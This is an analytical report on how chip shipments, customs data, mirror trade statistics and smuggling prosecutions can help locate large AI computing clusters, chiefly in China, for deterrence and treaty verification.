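# Tracking AI chip shipments, chip smuggling and data center equipment orders to locate large AI clusters

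## What procurement records are and what finding a cluster requires

AI accelerators, or AI chips, are processors built for training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100 and B200 are among the best known, and Huawei's Ascend 910C is one of the leading Chinese designs. A cluster is a large number of accelerators networked together at one site so that they can work on one task. The chips must be ordered, shipped, cleared through customs, delivered and installed, and so must the transformers, turbines and cooling equipment around them. Nearly every step produces paperwork, and together these records form the procurement trail. Economists use the trail to estimate how much computing capacity a country has, prosecutors use it to catch smugglers, and a government could use it to find a rival's clusters. Most of the public evidence concerns China, because the United States has restricted sales of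 its best chips there since 2022 and many people have looked for the chips that arrived anyway.

The interest in finding clusters comes partly from deterrence theory. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will disable any rival AI project that threatens to dominate them or escape human control, and that the prospect of this will deter such projects, roughly as fear of retaliation deters nuclear attack. They describe an escalation from espionage to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, and then to physical strikes on data centers, which they think some leaders may contemplate but probably won't need. Espionage comes first because a state must identify its targets before it can sabotage them, so the argument assumes that states can find their rivals' data centers.

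Arms control has the same need. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes that governments collect several years of sales records from chip makers and distributors and compare them with the clusters each country declares. It argues that even a classified government program probably bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) adds the suppliers of the many other specialized components in a data center. A treaty inspector can request these sales records, whereas a hostile state has to steal them or rely on what leaks.

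### From the chip factory to the data center

An Nvidia H100 starts as a die, a rectangle of circuitry on a silicon wafer, at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. During wafer testing, the factory burns a permanent identifier into the die. In the industry's standard version, this number encodes the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on it. An inspector with the circuit board in hand can read the number through the board's test pins without opening the chip's package. Naci Cankaya infers in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips it made* that TSMC keeps an archive of these identifiers, which seems very likely. Such an archive would list nearly every advanced AI chip except those China produces itself, but it would not show where any of them went.

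TSMC then packages the die together with stacks of fast memory, which only three companies make. Packaging capacity has been so scarce that analysts use it to estimate how many chips are made, but the estimates are rough. Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast that Amazon would get 1.1 to 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips in 2025. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), from the research group Epoch AI, puts the year's figure at about 2 million.

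Nvidia, which designed the chip, sells it and books the revenue. Chip designers can also trace individual devices. AMD's *Why Device Provenance Matters* describes a service that returns a signed manufacturing record when a customer enters a serial number. Outsiders mostly see the revenue. You et al. divided it by estimated prices and calculated that Nvidia had shipped 2.54 million Blackwell-generation chips through October 2025. Nvidia's chief executive gave a figure equivalent to 3 million, excluding China. The estimate is about 15 percent lower, which is a respectable error for a worldwide total.

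Next, a company such as Dell or Super Micro builds the chip into a server, often with seven others, and from then on the paperwork may describe only the server. US authorities have added their own record at this stage by placing location trackers in some server shipments, typically hidden in the packaging, according to Reuters' *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (August 2025). Reuters could not establish how often they did this. A tracker in the packaging can no longer locate the server once the packaging is thrown away.

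The server may then go straight to its operator or pass through distributors and resellers in several countries. Because a chip can change hands several times, CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, 2026) proposes making one body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) urged the US government to require a notification for every export, reexport and change of ownership of a controlled chip. Without such notifications, each seller knows the next buyer, but perhaps nobody knows the whole chain. An importer files a customs declaration, a truck delivers the crates, and technicians install the servers in a hall whose owner has by then dealt with builders, planning officials and a power company.

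| Stage | Record it creates | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | Identifier in each die; production archive | The manufacturer; anyone holding a chip can read that chip's number |
| Packaging | Packaging allocations; memory deliveries | The manufacturers and their customers; analysts estimate totals |
| Chip designer | Orders, serial numbers, revenue | The designer; the public sees revenue |
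| Server assembly | Parts lists, invoices, shipping papers | The server maker and its customer; investigators with legal powers |
| Distributor or reseller | Purchase and resale invoices; statements about the end user | The two parties to each sale; investigators with legal powers |
| Importer | Customs declaration | Customs authorities; the public sees totals and, for some countries, single shipments |
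| Data center | Tenders, project approvals, delivery and installation logs | The operator and its government; the public sees what they publish |

Outside investigators rely on publicly available records. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registries to trace restricted Nvidia chips. It counted only chips that a document explicitly mentioned, and says its totals almost certainly understate the flow of chips.

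The records in the table are awkward to use for finding clusters in China. Those that count chips best are near the top, in Taiwan and the United States, where the US government can ask for them, but those that contain an address are at the bottom, held by the Chinese operator and the Chinese state. For chips that China makes itself, the records in the top rows are also held in China. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output of Ascend accelerators, collected by You and colleagues, ranged from the US Commerce Department's 200,000 to about 800,000 from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China.

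### Five questions

People who talk of "finding" a cluster usually mean several things at once. It helps to take them apart:

1. Does the cluster exist?
2. How big is it?
3. Where is it?
4. Who uses it, and for what?
5. When will it run?

Analysts can sometimes use an invoice, tender or customs table to answer only one of these five questions, so they need to identify which ones each record covers.

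Evidence that 100,000 chips entered a country does not show that a 100,000-chip cluster exists there, because the chips may be in one hall or spread across two hundred university server rooms. Totals can, however, set a ceiling on the size of a hidden cluster. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, subtracts those with a known or probably traceable owner, and is left with something on the order of a million. No hidden cluster can be much larger than that. This ceiling is too high to rule out much, since a million H100s would draw roughly a gigawatt, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces.

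Size needs a common unit because a count that mixes old and new chips means little. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s that would match the hardware's peak 8-bit performance, meaning the most operations per second it can carry out on numbers stored in eight bits. An H100's peak is about 1,980 trillion operations per second. You et al. assume 1,500 to 1,600 trillion for Huawei's Ascend 910C, so each 910C is worth a little under 0.8 H100e. Their estimate of some 600,000 910Cs made in 2025 therefore comes to about 460,000 H100e. These peaks are specification-sheet ratings, and memory, networking and software determine how much of the peak a real cluster reaches. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which uses the same unit, warns against relying on the operation count alone.

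The best numbers on location are again those that Koopmanschap and Barten take from Epoch AI. Its researchers could match 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 78 percent, to the company that owns them, but had identified the buildings for only 15 percent. The gap is partly a matter of effort, since the catalog of buildings covers only large sites that public sources can confirm, and a determined search would find more. Still, identifying a chip's owner does not establish its location. China is worse documented than average. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts all mainland customers into a single category with no breakdown by company, so the 1.12 million chips it assigns to China are not among the 15.7 million.

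Satellites can supply some of the missing addresses. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that imagery reliably reveals data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, because their cooling equipment is conspicuous. Their judgment rests on one open-source study and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the data center. Imagery would also leave many candidates, since they cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above that size worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Cooling towers don't show whether the racks inside a building hold accelerators or ordinary web servers, and procurement records could help tell the two apart.

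Procurement records are weakest at showing who uses the chips and for what. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks "ownership, not usage", and notes that most developers of leading models do not own the chips they train on. OpenAI's capacity comes mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's comes from Google and Amazon. Even a perfect record of chip purchases would therefore identify the chips' owner but not the developer using them. The user may also be in another country. Epoch AI's study of smuggling explains that US rules generally let Chinese customers rent chips that stay outside China. The chips' purpose can also change without a new purchase, since the same racks can train a new model one month and answer customers' queries the next.

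Estimating when a cluster began operating requires knowing the lag between acquiring chips and running them, which few records show. In early January 2026, You and colleagues thought it very likely that Amazon had acquired a million Trainium2 chips for a campus in Indiana, but they could not confirm that all of them were running, even though Amazon publicizes the site. When staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) charted planned clusters through 2030, they left out China because they had too little information on its projects, and they treated their figures for its existing clusters as lower bounds.

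### Targeting intelligence

Armed forces have their own standard for answers to these questions. NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, defines a target broadly, as any area, structure, object, person or group against which a force can use a capability to create an effect. The United States entered a reservation, defining a target more narrowly as an entity or object that "performs a function for the threat". Function is the fourth of the five questions, and under the American wording a data center full of accelerators does not become a target just by being large and belonging to a rival. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3370.01B* (2016), the American instruction on developing targets, sets out basic, intermediate and advanced stages of work on each target, as well as a vetting process.

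Targeting intelligence is information precise, current and certain enough to choose a site for attack and to justify the choice. It has to answer all five questions about one site at one time. For AI, the choice is especially hard to justify because Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish destabilizing projects from data centers that only run consumer services.

Most published work on Chinese computing capacity estimates a national total. Epoch AI, for example, calculates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or capacity rented abroad. This figure is useful for judging whether export controls work, but it does not show where the chips are.

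Proof in a criminal case is more certain than most intelligence, but a prosecutor only has to prove that a particular person knowingly broke the law. An attempt can be enough, in which case the chips may never have reached China. If they did, the court can convict the exporter without learning which building they ended up in, and the verdict may come years after the shipment.

### The controls, 2022 to 2025

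Whether a shipment was contraband depends on the US export controls in force at the time. These controls require a government license to send certain goods to certain countries or users. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them.

- October 2022: BIS requires a license to sell China chips that exceed set limits on both computing power and the speed of their links to other chips. The limits cover Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia offers Chinese buyers the A800 and H800, with slower links.
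- October 2023: BIS drops the test for link speed and tightens the rest, which brings the A800 and H800 under control. Nvidia designs the H20, with much less computing power, to fit the new limits.
- April 2025: The government requires a license for the H20 as well, and for AMD's comparable MI308.
- July 2025: It reverses itself and tells Nvidia that it will license H20 sales.

Shipping a crate of H800 servers without a license was ordinary trade in the summer of 2023 and a violation in the summer of 2024, though the crate and its customs entry may look the same in both cases. A later rule, which the Institute for Progress has analyzed, allows licensed sales of chips up to the level of Nvidia's more powerful H200.

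## What customs records and trade statistics show

Governments compile trade figures mainly to track tariffs and trade balances, and they normally publish totals. Each entry gives a product code, a partner country, a month, a value and often a quantity. An entry can show the dollar value of computers Taiwan sent to Malaysia in April, but not who bought them. The totals are compiled from customs declarations, which name the sender and receiver and describe the goods, often in the shipper's own words. Most governments keep declarations confidential, but some release them or let commercial data firms sell them. An investigator with access to them can occasionally track a single crate.

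Trade statistics cover nearly everything that traders declare, but they don't identify the companies involved. Individual customs declarations do, but outsiders can read them for only some countries and can recognize an AI chip in them only if the shipper identified it as one.

### Product codes

Customs services classify goods with the Harmonized System, a list of numbered product codes. Nearly all countries share the first six digits, and each may add more. The shared list has no entry for AI accelerators, so analysts pick the codes that seem closest, and their choices differ. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia files its servers under 8471.50 and its accelerators and graphics cards under 8473.30. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from the trade-data site OEC, uses 8542.31 as a proxy for AI chips and 8471.80 for servers.

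| Code | Rough scope | AI hardware analysts look for in it | What else it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units of computers | Servers, as Nvidia files them | Ordinary web and office servers |
| 8471.80 | Other computer units | Servers, in OEC's figures | Assorted add-in devices |
| 8473.30 | Computer parts and accessories | Accelerators on cards or boards | Motherboards, memory modules, gaming cards |
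| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Bare chips | Processors for phones, cars and appliances |

OEC counts $304 billion of worldwide imports under customs code 8542.31 in 2023, much of it unrelated to AI. Its $35 billion total for 8471.80 also includes goods unrelated to AI, and it leaves out any server that the seller filed under 8471.50. World Trade Atlas, a small data site, calls its own "AI-related" category an editorial grouping and warns that the codes cannot isolate accelerators.

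Longer customs codes would help a little. *GPU Market December 2024* (2024), a market-research report, places graphics processors mainly under the ten-digit code 8473.30.1180, but uses six-digit codes instead because not every country reports ten digits. Even the ten-digit code, which comes from the American tariff schedule, also covers other circuit boards. Prices are probably a better clue. An eight-chip AI server can cost $300,000, many times as much as an ordinary one, so an analyst who has both the value and the number of units can make a decent guess at what was in a single consignment. This is harder with monthly totals, which average expensive and cheap machines together.

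The customs code can also change as the hardware moves between countries. An accelerator may leave one country as a bare chip under 8542.31, enter another on a board under 8473.30, and leave that country inside a server under 8471.50. Someone who tracks only the server code will see the second country exporting AI hardware that it apparently never imported.

Many of the chips and servers originate in Taiwan, but not all trade databases list Taiwan separately. BACI, which researchers use because it reconciles the figures of about 200 countries, puts Taiwan in a category called "Other Asia, nes" (not elsewhere specified), according to World Trade Atlas. Researchers who need figures for Taiwan's exports alone have to use Taiwan's own statistics.

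### The surge from Taiwan to Malaysia

According to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025), Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of graphics processors in the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.877 billion in all of 2024. Imports in April alone were $2.74 billion. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $2.401 billion in March. If that figure belongs to the same series as the April figure, March and April accounted for about 80 percent of the four-month total.

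The numbers came from the Taiwanese government, but TrendForce, a market-research firm, took them from the news site TechNews, which took them from an account on X. The label seems to have changed from "computer systems" to "GPUs" along the way. Tom's Hardware, writing about the same surge, acknowledged that product codes alone could not separate AI servers from cheap laptops. The timing and size of the jump make AI servers by far the most likely cause, but the official figures don't confirm it.

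Many people suspected that the servers shipped to Malaysia were on their way to China. Buyers may instead have been rushing to get them before May 15, 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect. This Biden-era rule would have limited chip exports to most of the world. The US government announced that month that it would withdraw the rule, and never enforced it, but buyers in March could not have known that.

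The third possibility is that Malaysian data centers needed the servers themselves. If the whole $6.45 billion went on eight-chip H100 servers at $300,000 each, it would have bought 21,500 servers with 172,000 chips. At roughly 10 megawatts per 10,000 chips, they would draw about 170 megawatts. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) puts the capacity of Malaysia's data centers at 1.4 gigawatts by November 2026. The data centers could have housed the entire surge, at least once the halls then under construction were ready. People in the industry told Teoh that about half of that capacity serves the Chinese market, so a server that stayed in Malaysia may still have had a Chinese user.

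### Mirror statistics and the Malaysia gap

If some of the servers did move on to China, Chinese customs officers may have recorded their arrival. An honestly declared shipment from Malaysia to China should appear in both Malaysia's export records and China's import records. Economists have long compared such records, a method known as mirror statistics, to look for tariff evasion.

Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Epoch AI, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian records of server trade between the two countries. Over 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. That leaves $3.2 billion of Chinese imports with no matching Malaysian export record.

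Smuggling would produce this pattern, because a smuggler has a reason to deceive Malaysian customs but not Chinese customs. Anyone sending restricted chips from Malaysia to China without an American license has cause to hide it. Since July 14, 2025, Malaysia has also required exporters of advanced US chips to obtain a permit and give 30 days' notice, as Bloomberg's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025) reported. The exporter would therefore name another destination or call the servers something else. For most of that period, the importer in China had no comparable reason to lie, since the restriction was American. False descriptions do occur. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) describes servers declared as "computer components", and Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers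 with AI chips* (2026) describes others declared as electric components.

Epoch AI describes the data as consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips, but the data could also have other explanations. Mirror statistics rarely match even for honest trade. Statistical offices normally credit an import to the country that made the goods, regardless of where they were shipped from, and an export to the last destination the exporter knows of. Following one server along different routes shows where it would be recorded under these conventions.

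| Route of the server | Malaysia's exports to China | China's imports from Malaysia | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembled in Malaysia, sold directly to China | Appears | Appears | Almost none |
| Assembled in Malaysia, sold to a dealer in Hong Kong or Singapore, then sent to China | Missing; counted as an export to the dealer's country | Appears | Adds its full value |
| Assembled in Taiwan, sent on through Malaysia, origin declared correctly | May appear as a re-export | Missing; counted as Taiwanese | None, or narrows it |
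| Assembled in Taiwan, misdescribed on leaving Malaysia, declared in China as Malaysian | Missing | Appears | Adds its full value |

Only the last route involves a false declaration. The second can be legitimate, or it can be smuggling if the server contains restricted chips, and the records would look the same in either case.

Shipping costs make little difference. Import values usually include freight and insurance, while export values usually don't, but servers are so expensive that flying them adds little to their price. Adding even 10 percent to Malaysia's $0.6 billion gives only $0.66 billion.

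Free zones explain half of what needs explaining. These are areas, often beside ports and airports, where goods can land and leave again without formally entering the country, and many governments leave such transit out of their trade figures. A Taiwanese server that spent a week in a Malaysian free zone might therefore be missing from Malaysia's exports. China should still have recorded it as Taiwanese, however. For the free zone to account for the gap, the importer must also have put down Malaysia as the country of origin, by mistake or on purpose. (A factory inside a free zone is a different case, because the server really is Malaysian and its export may or may not enter the national figures, depending on the accounting rules.)

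The remaining explanation, and the most serious rival to smuggling, is that servers were assembled in Malaysia and reached China indirectly. Malaysia makes servers in large numbers. TrendForce (2025) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn began mass production of server racks in Johor, the state next to Singapore, in 2023 and added a motherboard line in 2024. Super Micro's new capacity there began shipping at the end of 2024 and can produce up to 5,000 racks a month. At a modest $100,000 a rack, $3.2 billion would be a little over six months of that output. Assembly in Johor would not create a gap by itself, because Malaysia and China would both record a direct sale. But Hong Kong and Singapore are ordinary trading hubs for electronics. If a dealer in either place resold a Johor server to a mainland customer, China would record it as Malaysian, while Malaysia would have recorded an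 export to somewhere other than China.

The country listed in trade statistics can easily mislead readers about which country's companies supplied the goods. China's imports of chipmaking machines from Malaysia more than doubled in 2025 to $3.4 billion, while those from the United States fell to about $2 billion. Yet American companies remained a vital source of advanced tools, according to a Nikkei Asia analysis that KrASIA published. Several of those companies have factories in Southeast Asia.

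Some of the gap is very probably smuggling, given what Malaysian officers have found in crates at the airport, but the two totals aren't enough to show how much. It would help to know how many servers Malaysia recorded as exports to Hong Kong and Singapore, because a large surplus there would support the innocent explanation. Value per server would also help, since ordinary servers are much cheaper than AI servers. But value wouldn't settle the matter for the period before April 2025, when Nvidia could still sell H20 chips to China without a license and an expensive AI server might have been legal.

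The monthly figures can also help show what the gap consists of, because Malaysia's July 2025 permit rule covered advanced American AI chips but not ordinary servers. If the gap came from ordinary servers shipped indirectly, it should have stayed about the same after the rule. A gap made up of restricted chips should have changed that summer, either shrinking as smugglers gave up or widening as they hid more. The test is imperfect because the United States changed its own rules on the H20 in April and again in July.

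The gap isn't an upper limit on smuggling through Malaysia either, because it would miss a smuggled Taiwanese server whose Chinese importer truthfully declared its origin, or one that both sides misdescribed. At $300,000 per eight-chip server, $3.2 billion would buy about 85,000 H100s. These would make a large cluster if they all went to one place, but they are only about an eighth of the total smuggled into China through 2025, for which Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e.

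### National shares

Epoch AI has also used customs data to work out where the world's AI chips have gone. Its AI chip imports explorer, which Lucio Melito and Juniewicz introduced in October 2026, combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production. The production data is necessary because customs records omit chips that never cross a border, and China in particular makes many of the accelerators it uses. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, by this method, 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

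Adding up known clusters one by one gives a similar picture. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (April 2025) does this and finds about three quarters of the computing power in the United States and 15 percent in China. The agreement on the American share is reassuring because the two methods have different weaknesses. A list of clusters omits the ones nobody has noticed, while customs totals omit or misplace hardware that traders misdeclared. The results for China differ more, which is unsurprising because much less is public, and the dates and coverage also differ.

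The 10 percent is also about double Epoch AI's ownership estimate of 5 percent, which leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI thinks smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's total, so including them would raise its estimate to about 7.5 percent. The remaining difference may come from the periods covered or the methods, and it roughly indicates how uncertain even national estimates are.

The Malaysian servers complicate any tally of this kind. If Taiwan recorded a server as going to Malaysia, and China later recorded it as arriving from there, an analyst has to move it from Malaysia's column to China's. If the Chinese importer described it as something else, it stays in Malaysia's column. Many such errors would have little effect on estimates of national shares, because $3 billion is small compared with worldwide spending on AI chips. But they could change the conclusion about whether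 China has one more large cluster than it admits.

### Following single shipments

Investigators can avoid some of these ambiguities by using individual customs declarations instead of trade totals. C4ADS (2026) found 50 export shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, which is close to the price of one eight-chip server. The declarations listed the chips by name, so investigators did not have to infer them from product codes.

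All Eyes on Wagner, a group of open-source investigators working with the organization INPACT, identified six shipments of A100 and H100 chips, worth $642,060 in total, bound for two Chinese companies.

In one case, a Vietnamese firm sent consignments of 8 and 16 A100s to a company in Hong Kong in July and October 2024. The investigators looked up the Hong Kong company in the commercial register and found a press article that described it as a subsidiary of a listed electronics manufacturer in Suzhou. They also linked the Vietnamese firm to a website belonging to the same group. This is about as much as the method can reveal. It gave the investigators the number and model of the chips, the months they were shipped, and a corporate parent in a named city, but it did not show whether the manufacturer kept the chips, sold them or forwarded them to a customer.

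In February and March 2025, a logistics company exported two consignments from Malaysia to China by air, one labeled "A100 GPU baseboard" and the other "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100". The second product does not exist, since GeForce is Nvidia's line for gamers and the H100 is a data center chip. The investigators suspect the label was a deliberate disguise, though it could also have been a clerical error. The first label is vague, because Nvidia's A100 baseboards carry either four or eight chips. The exporter named on the documents was only the freight forwarder, and the investigators could not identify the supplier.

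They had a name for the buyer in China and an address in Chengdu's High-Tech Zone, but they could not find the company. They suggested that the chips could have benefited a large Huawei-backed computing center in Chengdu, noting that the zone is a national hub for AI. The evidence for this is little more than proximity. A high-tech zone contains many companies, and a firm that nobody can find may have been set up only to receive the goods. The declarations do not come close to showing that smuggled H100s are running in a particular building.

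The sums that investigators have traced in this way are tiny beside the discrepancies in the totals:

| Evidence | Period | Value | Most precise thing it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Eyes on Wagner's six shipments | 2024–2025 | $0.64 million | A buyer and a city or district |
| C4ADS's 50 shipments | 2023–2025 | $13.4 million | Individual shipments and their routes |
| Juniewicz's gap between Chinese and Malaysian figures | 2024–2025 | $3.2 billion | A pair of countries |
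| Malaysia's imports reported by TrendForce | January–April 2025 | $6.45 billion | A pair of countries |

The Malaysia gap is about 240 times as large as C4ADS's 50 shipments combined, even though those shipments also cover two other transit countries and an extra year. This seems to reflect how little investigators can see, rather than a gap that is mostly innocent. They can only search declarations that somebody releases or sells, and a careful smuggler won't declare H100s as H100s, so the cases they find are likely to be the small and careless ones. Large flows do exist, and some are handled by companies whose ownership is hard to establish. According to press reports that C4ADS cites, a single Singapore-based importer, Megaspeed, brought in $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025.

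The 50 shipments are therefore also weak evidence of which routes matter most. Vietnam, India and Malaysia may appear in them because they are important corridors or because paperwork is easier to obtain there.

### How precise and how late

An analyst can nearly always use trade data to trace chips to a country. Customs declarations sometimes lead to a company and, through its registered address, to a city or district. They almost never lead to the building where the chips run, because a declaration has to identify the party responsible for the goods, which may be a trading firm, a forwarder or a subsidiary with a desk in an office block. Trade totals don't directly answer any of the five questions about a cluster, but they help bound how many chips a country could have. A declaration may also supply a name to look for in other records.

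A recorded import doesn't show that the chips are in use. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for shipment to the mainland. Hong Kong keeps its own customs statistics, and an analyst who combined them with the mainland's would count these stored chips as Chinese computing power. Export licenses are even weaker evidence of a working cluster. *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes American records of licenses granted between December 2025 and May 2026, whose entries are marked "Approved, not shipped".

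More detailed and consistent trade figures take longer to appear. Malaysia publishes its monthly totals quickly. Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics Bulletin* (2025) for April 2025 came out on May 20. The fuller statistics for 2025, in Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics 2026* (2026), came out on July 30, 2026. Databases that reconcile many countries' figures take longer. OEC's March 2026 account of AI trade stops at 2023, and World Trade Atlas had data through 2024 as of June 2026.

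Investigations based on customs declarations are slower because investigators must obtain the records and then search company registers. C4ADS published its findings in September 2026 on shipments that began in 2023. Epoch AI published its finding about Malaysia the same month, almost nine months after the end of the period it covers. By the time outsiders read about a shipment, the buyer has usually had plenty of time to install the servers or resell them.

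Governments can move faster and see more than the public can, and the United States has just created a new source of shipment data for itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule dated for publication on November 19, requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. American officials should therefore have names for many shipments that until now appeared in public data only as part of a country's total.

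The names on a license do not necessarily show what happens to the chips after delivery. Malaysia's trade ministry can ask the country's customs service for the original declarations, but on November 13, 2026 it said it was still checking whether chips brought into the country had since left. Teoh explains that Malaysia requires no license to import AI chips and does not oblige data centers to disclose their end users. The import declaration may well be the last document any government holds on a server that clears the airport in Kuala Lumpur.

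## What smuggling prosecutions and seizures show

Criminal investigators can trace servers beyond customs by demanding bank records, reading suspects' messages and questioning the people who moved the crates. Their cases are the most detailed public accounts of how restricted chips reached China, though much of the content is still allegation. An indictment sets out what prosecutors believe they can prove, and a guilty plea resolves the charges only for the person who pleads. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants in five American cases. The results so far include guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence.

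### The Super Micro case

The largest case involves the server maker Super Micro. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The US Department of Justice's announcement, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, alleges that they used a pass-through company, which buys equipment in its own name to send on to an undeclared buyer. The indictment identifies this firm only as Company-1, in Southeast Asia. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and sent them to its facilities in Taiwan, from where they went to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them and shipped them to China.

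Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They give no figure for the rest of the period, describing what went to China only as "massive quantities", so the true total is between $510 million and $2.5 billion.

The department did not say how many servers this was, and its descriptions are hard to reconcile. An FBI official said "hundreds of servers" were diverted to China, but the same announcement describes thousands of dummy servers built to stand in for them. At $300,000 to $500,000 each, $510 million would buy 1,000 to 1,700 eight-chip servers, or 8,000 to 13,600 chips. The announcement does not indicate that they all went to one building, but if they did, they would draw roughly 8 to 14 megawatts, about the size at which satellite images start to reveal a data center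 reliably.

These shipments came in the last weeks before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect, which fits the surge in shipments to Malaysia in the trade statistics. A rush to beat the rule and smuggling could each explain that surge, and the Super Micro case suggests that a single order can involve both.

Company-1 may be OBON, a little-known firm in Bangkok. Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) identifies Company-1 as OBON, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. Bloomberg could not reach OBON for comment, and American authorities have not publicly accused it of anything. Commercially available import records give the identification some support. OBON's imports under the code for AI servers fell steeply after Super Micro audited Company-1 and paused its shipments in October 2024, then rose again in April and May 2025,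 a pattern consistent with the indictment.

OBON had announced only a small data center in Bangkok. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the indictment alleges that the defendants helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had room for everything it was buying. Comparing a company's purchases with its available space and power is therefore a decent way to spot a pass-through company. This requires no access to China, but it doesn't show where the servers went.

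If OBON is Company-1, the biggest known case ran through Thailand. Neither the gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade figures nor C4ADS's 50 shipments covers that route, so the case would appear in neither.

The case also shows that an inspection can produce a false record. In August 2025, Super Micro's own compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at Company-1's storage sites. Prosecutors allege that the auditors saw non-working replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China. Several days later, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for a hold on all shipments to Company-1. In December, Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same replicas, with serial-number stickers, for a Commerce Department inspection. If the allegations are true, an analyst who trusted the August count would have placed about 17,000 chips in Southeast Asian warehouses when they were in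 China.

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask, and sentencing is set for September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang has not appeared in court, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). The accusations against Liaw and Chang are therefore untested, and a court can treat only Sun's part in the conspiracy as established. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders knew nothing of the scheme.

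### Other American cases

The US Department of Justice announced Operation Gatekeeper in December 2025, after obtaining guilty pleas. Its *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* says that Alan Hao Hsu and Hsu's Houston company, Hao Global, admitted smuggling and unlawful exports that October. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. Because that figure includes failed attempts, less than $160 million of chips may have arrived.

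More than $50 million for the purchases came by wire from China. KEDT (2025) reports that the local US attorney told reporters Hao Global was a shell company with almost no assets, and that part of the money came from a logistics firm in Hong Kong. Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China* describes one shipment that went from the United States to Singapore in November 2024 and then to Hong Kong. Agents stopped another shipment, of 32 chips, in Atlanta in February 2025.

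Prosecutors also charged Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, accusing them of conspiring with employees of two unnamed firms, a Hong Kong logistics company and an AI company in China. As of December 2025, these were still allegations.

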